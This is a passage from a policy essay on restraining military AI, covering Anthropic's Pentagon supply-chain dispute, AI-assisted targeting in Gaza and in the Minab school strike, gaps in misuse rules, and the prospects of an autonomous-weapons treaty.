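Company terms look like a stronger restraint, because a supplier can refuse to supply. They need no consensus among governments and can apply even to a state that blocks a treaty. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to use this leverage by seeking assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to the security of its systems.

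Each side has won in court so far. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the government's parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

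The appeals court's reasoning could affect any company that wants to do the same. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a company can hardly enforce its terms without some control over how its model behaves. If the ruling survives, the Pentagon will have more reason to call a supplier a risk when that supplier is better at enforcing limits.

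The government has a serious argument. Commanders need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that can alter the tool might, in principle, stop it from working. Voters can also remove a government that wages war badly, but they did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot dismiss them. Even someone who wants armies under firmer control might prefer that legislators set the limits. But the Pentagon could have protected its freedom of action by refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from another company, without branding Anthropic a danger. The California court's finding of retaliation suggests that the government wanted to do more than protect itself.

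Even if Anthropic wins, its terms would only partly restrain the military. The two assurances it sought would not stop an officer from using Claude to help choose targets, or an agency from using it for mass surveillance of foreigners. A company may also not know how a customer uses its model. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a deadly American strike in Iran.

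Other AI companies had meanwhile loosened their terms. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Meta, whose licence had ruled out military uses of its Llama models, made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors that November. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. All three companies had written these rules themselves and changed them on their own authority. The changes also weakened the position of any company that kept its restrictions, because the Pentagon had more suppliers to choose from.

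## Are militaries the main danger, and should misuse policy bind them?

Armed forces have used AI to choose or pursue targets in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and many civilians have died in all three wars. In most of the well-documented cases, a person piloted the weapon or approved the strike. The record is therefore better evidence of how armies use AI in general than of how weapons that choose their own targets behave.

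### Ukraine and Gaza

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals, which often cuts a pilot off from a small drone in the last seconds of its flight. Developers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine fields such small AI models at scale on modest hardware. Because a pilot still picks the target, these drones mostly fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

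There is weaker evidence of drones selecting their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had attacked without a human decision on a small scale, but the main evidence is the company's own statement. Human control did not protect civilians in Kherson province, where Russian drone operators could see on video whom they were attacking. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that the operators had hunted civilians there, killing almost 150, and called the killings crimes against humanity.

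In Gaza, the Israeli army acknowledges using the Gospel, a decision-support system that recommends targets such as buildings. Less is certain about Lavender, which rates people. Most public information about it comes from a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong about one time in ten. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male.

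The army denied using AI to decide who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts a human approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on how much scrutiny that approval involved. Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records.

### The school in Minab

In the 2026 Iran war, American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. It merges satellite images, drone footage, radar signals and intercepted communications, and suggests targets and ways to attack them. Officers supposedly reviewed each target struck. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

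On 28 February, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The site had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as one. The error was in choosing the target, since the UN mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*.

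The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the United States has not claimed responsibility, although the admiral in command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

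Reporters' sources have described several failures, which could all have happened together. Investigators found that targeters had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that military databases did not communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three people told CNN that officials had, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, that some officers trusted the system too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

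How much AI contributed is disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Armies made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999, American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps. If Maven made things worse, it was probably by speeding up the process. According to Bloomberg's sources, it cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, leaving less time for someone to notice an outdated record.

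Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, but there is no official account of who made it. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

If people did approve the strike, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it, because a cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved does not select its target. Maven does not attack by itself either. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained that commanders click on a screen to pick a target and the means to strike it. The proposed treaty could stop an army from removing that step, but it would not make anyone think before approving a strike.

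Two existing sets of rules did apply, namely the legal duty to verify targets and the voluntary Political Declaration, which calls for training against automation bias. Anyone who cites Minab as a reason for the treaty needs a further argument, for instance that armies working at this speed will soon drop the human step.

### How misuse policy leaves armies out

Most AI misuse policy would not have applied to Minab either. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. Its preamble explains that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also excludes national defence. When the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, it limited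 the panel's remit to non-military matters.

Ending these exemptions would achieve less than it seems, because the civilian rules are often weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models.

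Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that require extra safeguards, focus on what a model could help a user build. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a critical threshold for a model that "significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled actor" making a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its threshold for cyberattacks also mentions well-resourced experts, who could include a state's hackers. But an army's use of the same model to pick bombing targets would cross neither threshold.

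In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus on hypothetical weapons has hidden the harm that armies already do with AI in surveillance and targeting. Their main example is a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A targeting model needs far less computing power, so the order in effect exempted military use. They also warn that commercial models learn from personal data, which an army could use to find and target people, and that enemies could tamper with the training data. They would consider keeping military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

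Later evidence supports their point about computing power. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese dataset for training software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that doesn't need a giant model. They propose defining the weaponisation of AI by its intent and effects, with reference to the law of war, and testing systems for dangerous abilities.

Companies screen for weapons-making because they don't know most of their users, which is the best answer to *Mind the Gap*. A firm with millions of customers can't investigate each one, so it has to build refusals into the model. It does know when it is selling to the Pentagon, and can set conditions in a contract, although Anthropic's dispute shows how badly that can go. The word "hypothetical" is also out of date, since Schwab and colleagues count meaningful help towards biological and chemical weapons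 among the risks of current models. And as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, the Israeli systems were not general-purpose models, so stricter rules for such models would not have applied to them. Their critique is a good reason to regulate military targeting as well, without giving much reason to worry less about pathogens.

### Would new rules add anything?

Russia and other opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. The Minab strike gives them some support, because the UN mission found a violation under existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

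Treaty supporters can reply that a duty to do what is "feasible" leaves a lot to the army's judgement, and that outsiders usually assess compliance only after people have died. The UN investigators wrote to the US government three times and got no answer. Specific limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration would let a military lawyer spot a breach before launch. This is a good argument for rules on autonomous weapons, but it applies much less to cases like Minab, where the duty was already clear and people failed to carry it out.

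The question of verification is harder to answer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for software, and an army could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one with an update after the inspectors had left.

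But states have made weapons treaties with no verification system, such as the protocol on blinding lasers. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including the operator's actions, for investigators to check later. This could work between governments willing to open their records, but the Pentagon's silence about Minab suggests that few may be willing. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control, concede that its time "may not be now" and suggest measures to increase transparency in the meantime.

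### Would rivals cheat?

Some states would probably break a ban. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A ban also has to hold during a war in which breaking it would help, and the two precedents that campaigners cite most often offer conflicting evidence on whether it would.

States banned blinding lasers in 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing one and the United States had its own programmes. China, Russia and the United States later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. The weapon was easy to give up because blinding enemy soldiers gives armies little advantage over shooting them. Armies also kept their rangefinders and dazzlers, since the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

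Landmines are more useful. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that. The treaty still has around 160 members, and they have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the countries that left were the ones that most expected to need mines.

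Autonomous drones look more like mines than lasers, because they help a defender who is short of soldiers. The two-tier approach would ease the pressure to abandon a ban by leaving missile defences and many attacks on vehicles legal. The ban on targeting people would still be under pressure, because an outnumbered army whose signals are jammed would want drones that can find enemy infantry without a pilot. Campaigners are right that bans can hold without every major power joining, but this one would be harder to keep than the ban on lasers.

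### Could the weapons spare civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, can combine information from many sensors, and could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying such machines until they performed at least as well as people.

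The Kherson killings are the kind of crime Arkin had in mind, since software that blocked attacks on civilians might have stopped the pilots. After Minab, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A system that compared old records with new images might well have detected a school.

But a commander who wanted to kill civilians would not install the refusal, and an autonomous weapon with Minab's outdated records could have made the same mistake. Arkin's argument also depends on performance that nobody has demonstrated in a crowded city. If armies did demonstrate it, the accuracy argument for banning such weapons would largely fail, and Stop Killer Robots would have to rely on its moral objection. Until then, Arkin's own condition supports restrictions. It also supports using AI to check human decisions, which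 the proposed treaty would allow.

### Swarms, pathogens and people who can't be deterred

The Future of Life Institute's film "Slaughterbots" put mass killing by small drones at the centre of the debate. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, criticised the film in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. He accepted that someone could build a small armed drone that recognises faces. But he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that defences would fail, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for an attack on the scale the film depicts. Stuart Russell and three colleagues at the institute replied in the same magazine that a treaty was needed to prevent mass production before it began, and that civilians could not count on the defences Scharre had in mind.

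The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Factories there make millions of small attack drones a year, so mass production is possible, and drone operators have attacked civilians. But soldiers hang nets over roads to stop drones, and jamming stops many of them. No known attack resembles the one in the film, but jamming would do little against a drone that needs no radio link.

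Even a successful drone swarm would kill roughly in proportion to the number of drones, but deaths from a pathogen that spreads from person to person aren't limited by the amount released. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people. A government that attacks also risks losing its cities and leaders, while someone who wants to die or expects never to be caught can't be deterred in the same way. This is a strong reason for anyone most concerned about the worst possible outcome to worry more about lone actors than about armies.

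So far they have not been able to make such a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, failed to kill anyone with anthrax before its sarin attack killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI could supply the skill that such groups lacked, so companies test whether their models can. Deterrence is also less reliable against armies than the comparison suggests. It may restrain one nuclear power from attacking another, but it did little to protect people in Gaza or Minab. Armies have done the most harm so far, but lone actors may be the main danger if the measure is how many people a single misuse could kill.

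### Do the two priorities compete?

Efforts to limit autonomous weapons and efforts to stop individuals from misusing AI compete for attention, but less for resources. Diplomats negotiate weapons treaties, while company staff test whether a model will help a user grow a virus, and neither group could easily do the other's job.

A treaty binding states could also help against terrorists. Scharre's reassurance rests partly on the difficulty of getting military-grade weapons in large numbers, which depends on how many of these weapons governments make and how well they guard them. Limits on production and transfer would make that reassurance more reliable, but they would not stop a group that builds its own drones. The models that Gupta and Reddie describe run on modest hardware, and a company's refusals don't help once the software is on the builder's own computer. Controls on explosives may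 matter more against small workshops than a treaty or company refusals.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how one treaty can cover both dangers. Its members gave up biological weapons and agreed to stop anyone on their territory from making them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include the same duty. But the Soviet programme showed that governments may secretly break such rules while enforcing them on their citizens.
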